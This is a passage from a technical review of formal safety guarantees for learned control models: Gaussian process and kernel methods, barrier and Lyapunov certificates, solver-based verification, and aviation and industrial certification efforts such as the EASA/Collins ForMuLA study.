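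In one test, a simulated car had to gain momentum between two hills. A model trained on 500 transitions predicted the effect of five actions, with ε = 0.1. The position bound widened from 0.02 to 0.225 on either side of the prediction, and the velocity bound widened from 0.02 to 0.595.

The method can also include a feedback controller. For a one-variable system without control, the bound grew from 0.165 to 0.186 over five steps. With a stabilising controller, it shrank slightly, to 0.163. In a system with three variables, one bound stayed at 0.165 even though the true dynamics shrink that variable. According to the extended version of the paper, *Safety Guarantees for Planning Based on Iterative Gaussian Processes* (2019), adding the controller barely increases the computation.

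The tube covers trajectories of the Gaussian process, not those of the physical system. Polymenakos and colleagues assume that the true function is itself a draw from the process, and they leave modelling error to future work. They ran 1,000 trajectories of the simulated car, and 91.6% stayed within the bounds, just above the 90% target. Such a narrow margin is surprising because the method's main term is usually very loose. Modelling error or the spread of the starting states may explain the trajectories that left the bounds.

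To extend the guarantee to the real system, an engineer could replace the bound on random draws with an error bound for a fixed function, such as βσ(x), and enlarge each box accordingly. The guarantee would then depend on B, as it does in the cell-based method.

### Convergence and the number of state variables

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, prove how fast a finite model learned from data approaches the correct one. Their plant has random disturbances of unknown distribution, so the same state and action can lead to different next states. They use kernel density estimation instead of a Gaussian process, estimating the probability density of the next state by adding up small bumps, one placed at each data point. They also estimate how quickly this density changes with the current state, which determines how small the cells have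 to be.

For n data points and d state variables, the error in the transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)) if the density is smooth enough. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data with two state variables and 512 times as much with six. One example with a single state variable matches this rate closely. Raising the number of points from 10,000 to 100,000 narrowed the range for the density's steepest slope, whose true value was 0.097, from 0.022–0.175 to 0.057–0.142.

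Zhang and Soudjani also bound the error in the computed probability of meeting the requirement. The bound has two parts. One is proportional to the cell size and the number of steps, and the other is the number of steps times the number of cells times the error in a single transition probability. Since both parts grow with the number of steps, the theorem covers only requirements with a time limit. The theorem is also asymptotic. It ignores terms that vanish as the amount of data grows, so it gives no strict error limit for a particular dataset, whereas Skovbekk and colleagues aim for intervals that hold for the data at hand. All of Zhang and Soudjani's examples have one or two state variables.

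The main limit of any method based on cells is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in branch and bound. At the nonlinear example's resolution of 128 divisions per variable, four state variables would require 268 million cells. The method needs an interval for every pair of cells under every action, so each action would require the square of that number of intervals. Refining only the undetermined cells kept the car's model to 309,092 cells, but almost a quarter of its state space was still undetermined after 35 hours. Barrier certificates avoid this growth in cells by using a single function of the state.

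## Stability and barrier certificates for systems learned from data

A certificate is a function that assigns a value to each state, like height on a map. If every possible step lowers this value, no trajectory can end higher than it started, because each trajectory is a chain of such steps. An engineer can therefore cover all trajectories by proving that the value decreases at every state. The hard parts are finding a suitable function and proving inequalities about it over a whole region.

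### The inequalities

A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. Write x′ = F(x) for one step of the closed loop, and place the target at 0. The function V must satisfy V(0) = 0 and, at every other state x in the region,

V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x).

For the system x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³, the function V(x) = x² meets these conditions between −1 and 1. A state of 1 stays at 1, and larger states grow without limit.

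A trajectory can leave the region where the inequalities hold even while V decreases. The proof therefore uses a bounded set of the form V(x) ≤ c that lies entirely inside that region. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V never rises above c. In the example, any c below 1 works, so every start strictly between −1 and 1 leads to the target.

A barrier certificate proves safety, whether or not the system settles. For a system without randomness, the function W must satisfy three conditions:

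- W(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- W(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- W(F(x)) ≥ 0 whenever W(x) ≥ 0.

A trajectory that starts with W at or above zero can then never reach an unsafe state. In continuous time, the third condition instead requires W to increase wherever W(x) = 0.

Random disturbances usually rule out absolute safety, so a third kind of certificate bounds a probability. It reverses the sign, so that high values mean danger. W must never be negative, and there must be constants η < 1 and c ≥ 0 for which

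- W(x) ≤ η at every starting state,
- W(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
- the expected value of W(x′) is at most W(x) + c at every state.

The system then avoids the unsafe states for T steps with probability at least 1 − (η + cT). W starts at η or lower and rises by at most c per step on average, so the probability that it reaches 1 within T steps is at most η + cT.

The system x′ = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian noise with variance 0.01, starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and states beyond ±0.9 are unsafe. With W(x) = (x/0.9)², η is 0.309 and c is 0.0123, which proves that the system stays safe for 15 steps with probability at least 0.506. With W(x) = (x/0.9)⁶, η falls to 0.029 and c to 0.00006, and the proven lower bound rises to 0.970. The actual chance of failure is below one in a billion. A low certified probability may therefore reflect a poor choice of W rather than a dangerous system.

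### A region from which the learned model reaches its goal

In *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Forward Models*, Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) compute a region of starting states from which a given controller reaches its target, using a Gaussian process to predict the next state from the current state and action. They do this first for the mean prediction and then for the full predictive distribution, but in their experiments only the mean-prediction analysis led to a proof.

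If the next state is exactly the Gaussian process mean, the closed loop has no randomness, and the distance to the target can serve as the Lyapunov function. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At a given state, compute an upper bound on the distance to the target after one step. The bound comes from the slopes of the kernels between the state and the target.
2. Check whether this bound is below γ times the current distance, for a fixed γ below 1.
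3. Repeat the check on a grid. A limit on how fast the bound can change determines how fine the grid must be to cover the states between its points.
4. Join the successful grid points around the target, and return the largest ball centred on the target that fits inside.

Every trajectory that starts in the ball stays there and gets closer to the target at each step. This requires the model to map the target exactly to itself, because the bound is on the distance to the model's prediction at the target. A regression on noisy data rarely meets this condition, but an engineer could replace the target with a nearby fixed point of the model.

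Vinogradska and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated systems, each with two state variables. In the first, a car with a weak engine has to reach a point in a hilly landscape, and the model has 250 training points. In the second, a motor with limited torque has to balance a pendulum upright, and the model has 200 training points. They also simulated each learned model for 1,000 seconds from a grid of starting states and recorded which ones converged. In both cases the proven region lay inside the simulated one but did not fill it, because a ball cannot match an irregular region and the method rejects any trajectory that moves away from the target before returning.

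This proof applies to the model's mean, not the physical car or pendulum, but it can tolerate some model error. If γ is 0.9 and the ball has radius 0.5, an error of up to 0.05 per step cannot push the state out of the ball, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. The state's distance from the target then settles to at most ten times the error. A bound such as βσ(x) could supply the limit on the error. *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues, 2017) derives conditions under which the mean dynamics remain stable despite disturbances.

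### The full predictive distribution

In the second analysis, the next state is a random draw from the Gaussian process prediction. Because a Gaussian draw can be arbitrarily large, the state will eventually leave any ball around the target. Vinogradska and colleagues therefore look for starting states from which the system will be in a target region at a fixed time T with a required probability.

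The method approximates the state's distribution at each later step by a weighted mixture of fixed Gaussians, one for each point of a grid, so predicting another step takes only one matrix multiplication. For the car after 1.2 seconds, the mixture closely matched a large random simulation, while moment matching put most of the probability where the simulation had very little.

A proof also requires subtracting the largest possible approximation error from the computed probability. The bound on this error grows exponentially with the number of steps, while a finer grid reduces it much more slowly. For the 100-second horizon in the experiments, the required grid was too fine to compute. The published regions took about two minutes to calculate and agree with random simulation, but they are not proven.

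The random draws may also misrepresent the plant. They add a new, independent error at every step, whereas a real plant always deviates from the model in the same way at the same state. In the system x′ = 0.9x + e, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 spread the state around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, while a constant error of 0.1 drives the state toward 1.0.

The 2017 article adds that, for many priors, the distribution of the state converges to a single long-run distribution. This rules out some erratic behaviour, but the long-run distribution may not be concentrated near the target.

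### LUCID: a barrier fitted to recorded transitions

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) computes a probabilistic barrier certificate from recorded transitions, without first building a model of the plant. It takes a list of states, the state that followed each one, and a description of the starting and unsafe regions. The controller may be a neural network or any other fixed function of the state, because LUCID uses only data from the closed loop.

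The third barrier condition requires the expected value of W at the next state. LUCID estimates it with a conditional mean embedding, which for N transitions gives

E[W(x′)] ≈ k(x)ᵀ(K + NλI)⁻¹ W₊.

Here W₊ lists the values of W at the recorded next states, and λ is a small constant that the user chooses. The formula is the same as the one for the Gaussian process mean, with the values of W as the observations and Nλ as the noise variance. The estimate averages W over the next states recorded after similar states, so the user doesn't have to specify the distribution of the disturbances.

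W is still unknown, and the conditions must hold at infinitely many states. Two steps turn the search for W into a linear programme, an optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably.

First, LUCID restricts W to a constant plus a limited number of sine and cosine waves. W and its estimated expected value at the next state are then linear in the wave coefficients, so all three conditions become linear inequalities in η, c and the coefficients.

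Second, LUCID imposes the inequalities only on a lattice of states and makes them slightly stricter to cover the states between lattice points. This works because a sum of waves with a limited frequency cannot spike between closely spaced points. If the highest frequency is f cycles and the lattice has Q points along each of n axes, the largest magnitude anywhere is at most (1 − 2f/Q)^(−n/2) times the largest on the lattice. The excess is at most 1.7% for five cycles and 300 points on one axis, and at most 20% for four cycles and 70 points on each of three axes.

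The linear programme then minimises η + cT, which gives the highest certified probability for this family of functions. Casablanca and colleagues used 1,000 transitions for each of four simulated systems:

| System | State variables | Steps | Lattice points | Time | Certified safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear example | 1 | 15 | 300 | 1 second | 93.07% |
| First nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 108,900 | 4 min 38 s | 63.17% |
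| Second nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 108,900 | 3 min 20 s | 51.63% |
| Car overtaking under a neural-network controller | 3 | 5 | 343,000 | 93 min 56 s | 53.66% |

The linear example is the system x′ = 0.5x + w from above, for which the sixth-power function certified 97% when the dynamics were known. Simulations from selected starting states gave safety rates of about 95% to 100% for the four systems, so the bounds are loose for the last three. The lattice also brings back some of the exponential growth that certificates are supposed to avoid. With a fourth state variable, 70 points per axis would require 24 million lattice points.

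### Which system the percentage describes

The percentages in the table apply to the estimated transition behaviour, not to the simulated systems that produced the data. LUCID can cover the true system if the user sets a robustness radius at least as large as the estimation error. Casablanca and colleagues did not use one in these experiments.

Even a small radius could remove the guarantee. Their linear programme multiplies the radius by a limit on the size of W's coefficients and by the kernel's amplitude, then adds the result to c, which the probability bound counts once per step. For the first nonlinear system, the published settings give a coefficient limit of 16 and an amplitude of 1. A radius of 0.008 would therefore reduce the certified 63% to zero over five steps, unless the programme yielded a barrier with smaller coefficients. For the overtaking car, a radius of 0.003 would have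 the same effect. Estimation errors of this kind usually shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of samples, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 transitions. A guarantee for the true system would probably need much more data.

The choice of settings adds another bias. Casablanca and colleagues list 21 combinations for the first nonlinear system, with certified probabilities from 44.69% to 63.17%, and report the highest as the main result. Some of these settings change the estimator, so picking the highest probability favours estimators that make the system look safer than it is.

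If the true dynamics are known, LUCID can pass the finished barrier to dReal for a separate check. In the published linear example, however, the dynamics supplied for the check are x/2, without the noise. Such a check would accept c = 0 for W(x) = (x/0.9)², although the noise raises the expected value of W by 0.0123 at x = 0. A valid check must include the expectation over the noise.

### What the kernel and Gaussian process methods assume

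LUCID needs complete measurements of the state and independent transitions whose starting states are spread evenly over the whole region, including the unsafe states. For a car, a simulator can produce this data but a test driver cannot, because some of the starting states would put the car in space occupied by another car.

LUCID also assumes that the chosen kernel can represent the expected behaviour of the system. The function space of the Gaussian kernel excludes some smooth functions, including every nonzero constant function, although Casablanca and colleagues write that it contains them all. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026) develop the theory behind LUCID in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*. They argue that an assumption about a function space can be more flexible than a known slope limit, which several other barrier methods require. However, the function-space assumption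 is harder to check against physical knowledge of the plant.

According to Schön and colleagues, earlier barrier methods based on Gaussian processes often assume that the effect of the control input is known and learn only the rest of the dynamics. Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (November 2026) still make this assumption in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets*. They design a controller for a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where g is known and they learn f with a Gaussian process.

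They describe the safe region by a function h that is positive inside and zero on the edge, and choose a centre point x_c. The controller works with the transformed state

χ(x) = (x − x_c)/h(x),

which grows without limit as x approaches the edge. With h(x) = 1 − x² and a centre of 0, χ is 0.67 at x = 0.5, 4.7 at x = 0.9 and about 50 at x = 0.99. Any limit on the size of χ therefore keeps the state a certain distance from the edge. The controller cancels the learned part of the dynamics and pulls χ towards zero strongly enough to overcome the remaining model error. It also makes any two trajectories with the same external input converge towards each other.

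The error bound uses the formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, which requires a known upper limit on the RKHS norm of f. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated this limit from the simulation model, which an engineer with an unknown plant would not have. With 1,500 measurements, their guarantee holds with probability at least 0.998. They repeated the learning step on 200 new data sets and saw no violations of the error bounds.

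The conditions on the controller are strict. For the first test system, an oscillator with two state variables, the published settings allow a model error of at most about 0.019, while the learned function has a magnitude above 2 at the centre of the safe region. The method also needs at least as many independent inputs as state variables, which excludes an ordinary pendulum because its motor directly changes only the velocity, not the angle.

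LUCID's 93% probability concerns disturbances during operation, so up to 7% of runs could fail even with perfect knowledge of the plant. The 0.998 probability from Sangeerth and colleagues instead concerns noise in the training data, as do the probabilities in the cell-based method.

### Checking a proposed certificate

Once a certificate and the system's equations are fixed, a solver can check each condition by searching for a state that violates it. For the system x′ = F(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³ and the certificate V(x) = x², the solver searches for a nonzero x between −0.9 and 0.9 with V(F(x)) ≥ V(x). Z3 can decide this exactly because every term is a polynomial.

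dReal cannot prove this condition as it stands. Close to the target, V decreases by only about 0.75x². With a delta of 0.001, every state within about 0.037 of the target satisfies the loosened query, so the answer is delta-satisfiable. Engineers often exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the query for this reason. The proof then shows that trajectories come close to the target but not that they converge to it.

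Sum-of-squares programming proves polynomial inequalities without searching for violations. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative. In the example,

V(x) − V(F(x)) = (0.75x² + 0.25x⁴)(1 − x²).

The first factor is a sum of squares, and the second is positive between −1 and 1. This identity proves the decrease over the whole interval, including the states nearest the target. Software finds such identities by solving a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem over matrices.

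In *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems*, Zhang, Kazma and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a quadratic polynomial barrier for a wind turbine with three state variables. The controller may choose any permitted input that keeps the state safe.

| Condition | Z3 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier's safe set respects the safety limit | 0.01 s | 0.04 s |
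| A permitted input exists inside the set | 120.65 s | 5.77 s |
| A permitted input exists on the edge that keeps the state in the set | 126.08 s | 5.30 s |
| Total | 246.74 s | 11.11 s |

With multiplier polynomials of degree 2, sum-of-squares programming was about 22 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues did not time degree 4 because it required too much computation. In a second comparison, on a robot arm, the check took 9.47 seconds with sum-of-squares programming and 5.35 seconds with Z3. The two tools checked different barriers, so these times do not show which tool is faster.

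The printed sum-of-squares programme for the first condition contains an error. Setting one multiplier to 1 and the others to zero satisfies it for any barrier, valid or not. The 0.04 seconds is therefore a verification time only if the software solves a corrected version.

If no sum of squares of the chosen degree exists, the inequality may still be true. Z3, by contrast, can return a concrete violation. Semidefinite solvers also use rounded arithmetic, so their results need an exact check. Cao and colleagues rechecked seven certificates that another tool had accepted using sums of squares, and four failed.

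Gaussian kernels are poorly suited to this method. The software first has to convert every non-polynomial term into additional variables and constraints (Vinogradska et al., 2017). The car model above has 250 training points and two predicted state variables, so it contains up to 500 exponentials, and the resulting semidefinite programme would probably be too large to solve. A polynomial kernel avoids the conversion.

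### Certificates proposed by a language model

A solver can check a certificate but cannot easily find one. LLM2Cert, by Cao and colleagues, uses a language model to propose a formula for V or W and, where needed, a controller. The software tests the proposal at sample states, then sends each condition to an SMT solver or to Lean. If a condition fails, the language model receives the violating state or the error message and makes another proposal, up to five in total.

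Cao and colleagues collected 105 problems about stability and safety, 80 of them from earlier publications. LLM2Cert proved 81 of the 105, 63 with its first proposal and 18 after feedback and revision. It proved 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. The successful certificates had 296 conditions, of which SMT solvers proved 253 and Lean proved the other 43. Of the 51 problems that at least one of five earlier tools could process, LLM2Cert proved 40. The earlier tools together reported 19 successes, but only 11 of those met the exact conditions. They solved two problems that LLM2Cert did not.

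How a formula was found does not affect the strength of the proof. A language model may guess a barrier, but the barrier is accepted only if every condition is verified. Lean also checked the general theorems showing that these conditions imply stability or safety.

One of the proofs illustrates how much room a certificate can leave for error. The system has two state variables, and the proposed barrier is W(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the unit circle. The Lean proof shows that W increases along trajectories at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, so no trajectory can cross it outward.

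All 105 problems come with exact equations. If the equations in this example were a learned model, the same Lean proof would establish only that the model's trajectories stay inside the circle. The real system would also be safe if the model's error were small enough relative to the proof's margin. The slope of W on the circle is 2, so an error of size e in the predicted rate of change alters W's rate of increase by at most 2e. An error below 0.15 at every point of the circle is therefore small enough.

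That limit has to come from an error bound. For a Gaussian process model, an engineer can include the bound in the query and require that, wherever W(x) = 0,

∇W(x)·μ(x) − ‖∇W(x)‖·E(x) > 0,

where μ(x) is the predicted rate of change and E(x) limits the size of its error. Since E(x) depends on the standard deviation, the solver then has to handle the products of kernel values that make the variance hard to bound. The error bound has to be tight only near the edge of the safe set, which tells the engineer where additional measurements would help the proof most.

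## What safety assessors ask for: the Collins Aerospace and EASA study

An aircraft manufacturer must convince a regulator that its equipment is safe, and a proof about a learned model can be only part of the evidence. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a joint study of what such proofs can contribute.

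The test case is a neural network regression model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use its estimates, so its errors do not feed back into its inputs within seconds, as a controller's errors do. An overestimate could still leave a worn bearing in service.

Kernel models can also estimate remaining life. Slides by Collins Aerospace (2021) describe a Gaussian process model that does this from data on clogging filters. Collins Aerospace compared it with a neural network because it expected the Gaussian process to train better on small datasets. The ForMuLA demonstration covered only the neural network.

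### The properties as formulas

Collins also submitted the bearing estimator to the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the company's description of the three networks, which range from 5,500 to 28,000 neurons. Each takes a window of sensor readings from successive moments and returns one number. All activations are ReLU functions, max(0, z), so each network is piecewise linear.

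Write x for a recorded window of readings and f(x) for the estimated life. The robustness property requires that small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the estimate:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ whose selected readings differ from those in x by at most δ.

In the benchmark, δ ranges from 5% to 40%, and between 2 and 16 readings may change. If the estimate is 100 hours and ε is 10 hours, a verifier searches the permitted box for an x′ with an output above 110 or below 90. The property holds if no such x′ exists, as with the valve controller. Both output conditions are linear because x is a fixed recording, which makes f(x) a constant.

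Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes the same kind of requirement as an optimisation problem. With a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the output, the property holds if

max over x′ of max(f(x′) − u, l − f(x′)) ≤ 0.

If the true outputs over the box run from 94 to 107 hours, the maximum is −3, so the property holds with a margin of three hours. A branch-and-bound tool can prove this by finding any upper bound on that maximum that is at or below zero.

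The monotonicity property concerns changes in one direction. For readings that rise with wear, it can take the form

f(x′) ≤ f(x) for every x′ in which those readings are higher than in x, up to a set shift.

The benchmark uses shifts of 5% to 20%. This local form compares each shifted point x′ only with the recorded point x. An estimate that falls from 100 to 60 hours after a 5% shift and rises to 90 hours after a 20% shift would pass, even though the model then predicts a longer life for a more worn bearing. Ruling this out requires comparing every pair of inputs in the box.

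The third type, which Collins calls "if-then", requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. The valve limit f(x) ≥ −0.48 has the same form.

The names of these properties vary. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of Collins slides, uses "stability" for the response to small changes around training points and "robustness" for behaviour near the boundary of the permitted inputs. The benchmark uses "robustness" for the first property. Neither term refers to a closed loop settling at a target state, so an assessor needs the formula as well as the name.

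### Tools, results and scale

A requirement such as "small sensor errors never change the estimate much" applies to all inputs. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replace it with local properties around the points of the test dataset, which existing tools can check more efficiently. The team combines abstract interpretation with simulations that search for a violation. A property remains undecided if neither method settles it.

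The local proofs cover very little of the input space. Suppose 16 readings may each vary by 5% of their range in either direction. Each proof then covers a box that spans a tenth of the range along each of 16 axes, or 10⁻¹⁶ of the total volume. A controller with two inputs would need only 100 such boxes to cover its whole range. Real readings cluster near the recorded ones, so the boxes matter more than their volume suggests, but Kirov and colleagues leave both the empirical evidence and an analytical bound for this inference to future work.

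Current verifiers can handle the bearing networks. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, tools proved some properties and found counterexamples to others, typically taking between 1 and 37 seconds per property. A counterexample in this benchmark is weak evidence that the estimator is dangerous, because a script generates many of the properties around randomly chosen test points, with changes of up to 40%.

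The competition tools use the layered structure of a network, unlike the general-purpose SMT solvers in the electric-motor comparison. After the ForMuLA study, EASA still lists scalability as the main challenge, especially for models with many inputs.

Formal analysis has also found a fault in a learned model that steers an aircraft. Cofer describes how the verifier Marabou was used to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Unlike the bearing properties, the property checked here concerns a control decision, though it covers only one decision and not the flight that follows.

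### Where conventional software evidence falls short

Aviation software developers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that relies on requirements, reviews and tests. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes such standards as insufficient for AI-based systems, because data take over much of the role that requirements normally play.

Cofer gives structural coverage and traceability as examples. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run, which can expose missing requirements or unintended functions in ordinary software. A neural network reaches full coverage too easily for the measure to be informative. The same is true of a kernel sum, because it has no branches and a single test input can run every line. Traceability links each piece of code to a requirement. An individual network weight has no such link,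 and neither does an SVR coefficient.

Formal proofs can supply some of the missing evidence that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. EASA says ForMuLA was meant partly to identify formal methods that can serve as an efficient "means of compliance", a way of showing that a product meets a certification objective. The published summary does not recommend a particular tool.

### The rest of the assurance argument

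*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists the evidence needed in a certification case for a learned aircraft component. It covers the requirements, the data, the trained model, its conversion into executable form and its integration into the aircraft. Formal methods are one of several sources of evidence it includes.

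A proof cannot show that the property is the right one to require. A useless estimator that returned 500 hours for every bearing would pass every robustness and monotonicity check above. The limits also need justification. For example, the reason for accepting a 10-hour change in the estimate must come from the maintenance schedule and the way bearings fail.

In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe how a requirement becomes a formula. A safety engineer starts from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns the result into a concrete specification, and a formal-methods expert encodes it for a tool. They may have to repeat this several times because the three fields use different language. In one example, engineers ask whether a neural-network controller for a cooling tower can ever command a fan speed in a certain range. The tool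 tries to prove that the speed always lies outside the range. A counterexample is therefore an input that produces a desired speed, and a proof means that the controller can never command one.

Agogino and colleagues ask for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and for a description of the conditions in which the component will operate, called its operational design domain. A robustness proof covers every input in its box, including conditions nobody has measured. If all the training bearings ran in mild climates, the estimate could be provably stable at desert temperatures and still be wrong by hundreds of hours. The ForMuLA team used statistical methods alongside formal ones to assess data quality. The three subjects of MLEAP, a research project for EASA, were data representativeness, generalisation and robustness.

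None of the three ForMuLA properties compares the estimate with the bearing's actual remaining life, so showing that the model is accurate on new inputs requires test results or an error bound. For a kernel model, the bounds from the SafeOpt section could provide this evidence if an engineer can defend the assumed noise limit and RKHS norm. An assessor would probably question the norm first.

**The deployed code.** Agogino and colleagues distinguish between the trained model, its executable equivalent, and the component, which also contains the steps before and after the model. A proof about f(x) can hold even if the program passes temperature in Fahrenheit to a model trained on Celsius. Rounding adds a smaller difference between the model and the code, as with the valve controller. Fink and colleagues note that checking the final code can reveal errors made in translating the model, but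 that general software model checkers cannot handle large or deep networks.

The last step is to show that the component does not contribute to a failure of the aircraft. Engineers can design the system so that less depends on the model. In the collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, monitoring software assessed plans from the network and a backup planner, then chose which to fly. The tests included a deliberately defective network. The assurance case then depends heavily on the monitoring software and the backup planner, which engineers can build with conventional methods.

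Agogino and colleagues do not say how much of this evidence is enough for a given level of risk, so an applicant cannot tell from their list whether, for instance, a proof covering 99% of the input region would be acceptable.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA had no final rules on machine learning as of September 2026. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A planned second proposal would apply the first proposal's general framework to individual areas of aviation.

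According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. It does not assume neural networks, so SVR and GPR, which are both supervised methods, fall within its scope.

For a learned controller, the system's role may be a bigger obstacle than the type of model. The proposal covers Level 1, in which AI assists people, and Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. Level 3, advanced automation, so far appears only in Proposed Issue 03 of the AI Concept Paper, EASA's technical guidance. This draft, which EASA opened for a ten-week consultation, also adds reinforcement learning. A controller that operates without human involvement may therefore have to wait for later rules, whether it uses a network or a kernel.

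The industry standard is also still in development, according to *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov's abstract for a 2026 conference keynote. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation in the United States and Europe, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft has four stages: training, verification of the trained model, implementation, and integration. Nothing in these stages is specific to neural networks, but the outline is too brief to show whether the detailed objectives suit a kernel model.

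NASA's report takes a similar position. It defines a machine-learnt model as a "mathematical formula constructed by applying learning algorithms to data", which describes both SVR and GPR. But it focuses mainly on feedforward neural networks that engineers train offline and then leave unchanged. A GPR model fitted once before deployment also stays unchanged, but one that keeps adding measurements during operation, as SafeOpt's does, is outside that focus.

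Cofer suggests starting with two kinds of application. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, developers could treat the model as a black box and test it against its requirements. For more critical functions, up to the highest level, they could use models with a few scalar sensor inputs and known minimum and maximum values. They would then need to follow a full assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal proof, mathematical reasoning or very dense data. Many SVR and GPR control functions fit the second description. However, regulators do not have to accept this proposal, which comes from a researcher at one manufacturer.

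### Industrial plants

IEC 61511 is the main standard for chemical plants and other process industries. It applies to safety instrumented systems, which bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong, for example by closing a fuel valve. Fink and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the current version does not cover the use of neural networks in these systems.

Three newer documents do address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on AI and functional safety. According to Fink and colleagues, these recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. CERN has adopted their guidance for writing safety requirements, but in 2025 it had not yet applied the standards to its own neural-network projects.

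Fink and colleagues discuss only neural networks, so it is unclear how an IEC 61511 assessor would treat a support vector model. The assessor might regard a fixed formula with ten terms as ordinary application software, but its coefficients would still come from data instead of a written requirement. Cofer describes this difficulty for aircraft.

A plant operator can use the learned model only for everyday control and leave emergency shutdown to a separate conventional system. The safety case then depends mainly on the shutdown system, provided that it has its own sensors and valves and can react in time to anything the learned controller does. A proof that the controller's commands stay within limits could still support the assumptions about how quickly a dangerous state can develop.

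## How the model classes compare for assurance

EASA's first proposal does not prescribe a type of regression model, so an engineer can choose one that is easy to verify. But the model must also be accurate, fit in the controller's memory and compute its output in time. No published comparison described here measures all of these properties for all five common classes: SVR, GPR, polynomials, tree ensembles and neural networks.

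### A diesel engine controller

In *Systematic Comparison of Supervised Learning Methods to Reduce Calibration Effort*, Sastry V M, Garg and colleagues (2022) replaced part of a diesel engine's controller with learned models. The controller sets the valves that regulate the boost pressure from two turbochargers. Its physics-based models of the compressor and turbine contain more than a thousand numbers that engineers must calibrate, most of them entries in lookup tables. The team trained Gaussian-kernel SVR models and small neural networks on data from an engine simulation, then ran the whole controller on a simulated driving cycle.

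Both methods cut the number of calibration parameters by 97%, counting only the settings that an engineer chooses before training (24 for the six SVR models and 20 for the two networks). This reduction saves labour, but the count excludes the support vectors and network weights, which the training software sets and a verifier has to handle.

The neural networks did better than the SVR models on every criterion. The inaccuracy score, which adds the unexplained share of the variance to the largest relative error, was 0.35 for the networks and 0.44 for the best SVR models. Nitrogen oxide emissions over the driving cycle differed from those of the original controller by 9.75% with the networks and 10.15% with SVR, where the allowed difference was 10%. Compared with the physics-based models, SVR used at least 34 times as much memory and computing time on a combined score, while the networks used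 about 20% less.

The emissions results are close, and both come from a simulation. The largest deviations occurred during transients, which the steady-state training data did not cover.

Sastry V M and colleagues did not try to verify either model, but the published designs suggest that the networks would be easier to verify. The best SVR models form a chain, with the output of one used as an input to the next. Chaining improved the inaccuracy score from 0.57 to 0.44, but it nests exponentials inside one another, which a single kernel sum does not. The networks each have one hidden layer, of 14 and 15 neurons, and together contain only 327 weights and biases. Each neuron is a ReLU, which is either active or inactive, so the larger network has at most 32,768 linear cases. A program could check each case with linear programming and get an exact answer.

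### Errors in a computed safe set

GPR did best in a comparison in *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods* (Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos, 2022). The example is a pursuit between two identical cars. A standard numerical method computes a value at each state, and the sign of that value indicates whether the pursuer can catch the other car. Numerical errors can change the sign. At one state the computed value was 0.025 (escape), but a simulation with the computed controls gave −0.01 (capture).

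Vertovec and colleagues fitted regression models to 1,000 samples of this numerical error and compared them by cross-validation. The root-mean-square error was 0.027 for the best GPR model, 0.032 for the best tree, 0.042 for a linear model with products of inputs, and 0.046 for the best SVR model. They did not test a neural network.

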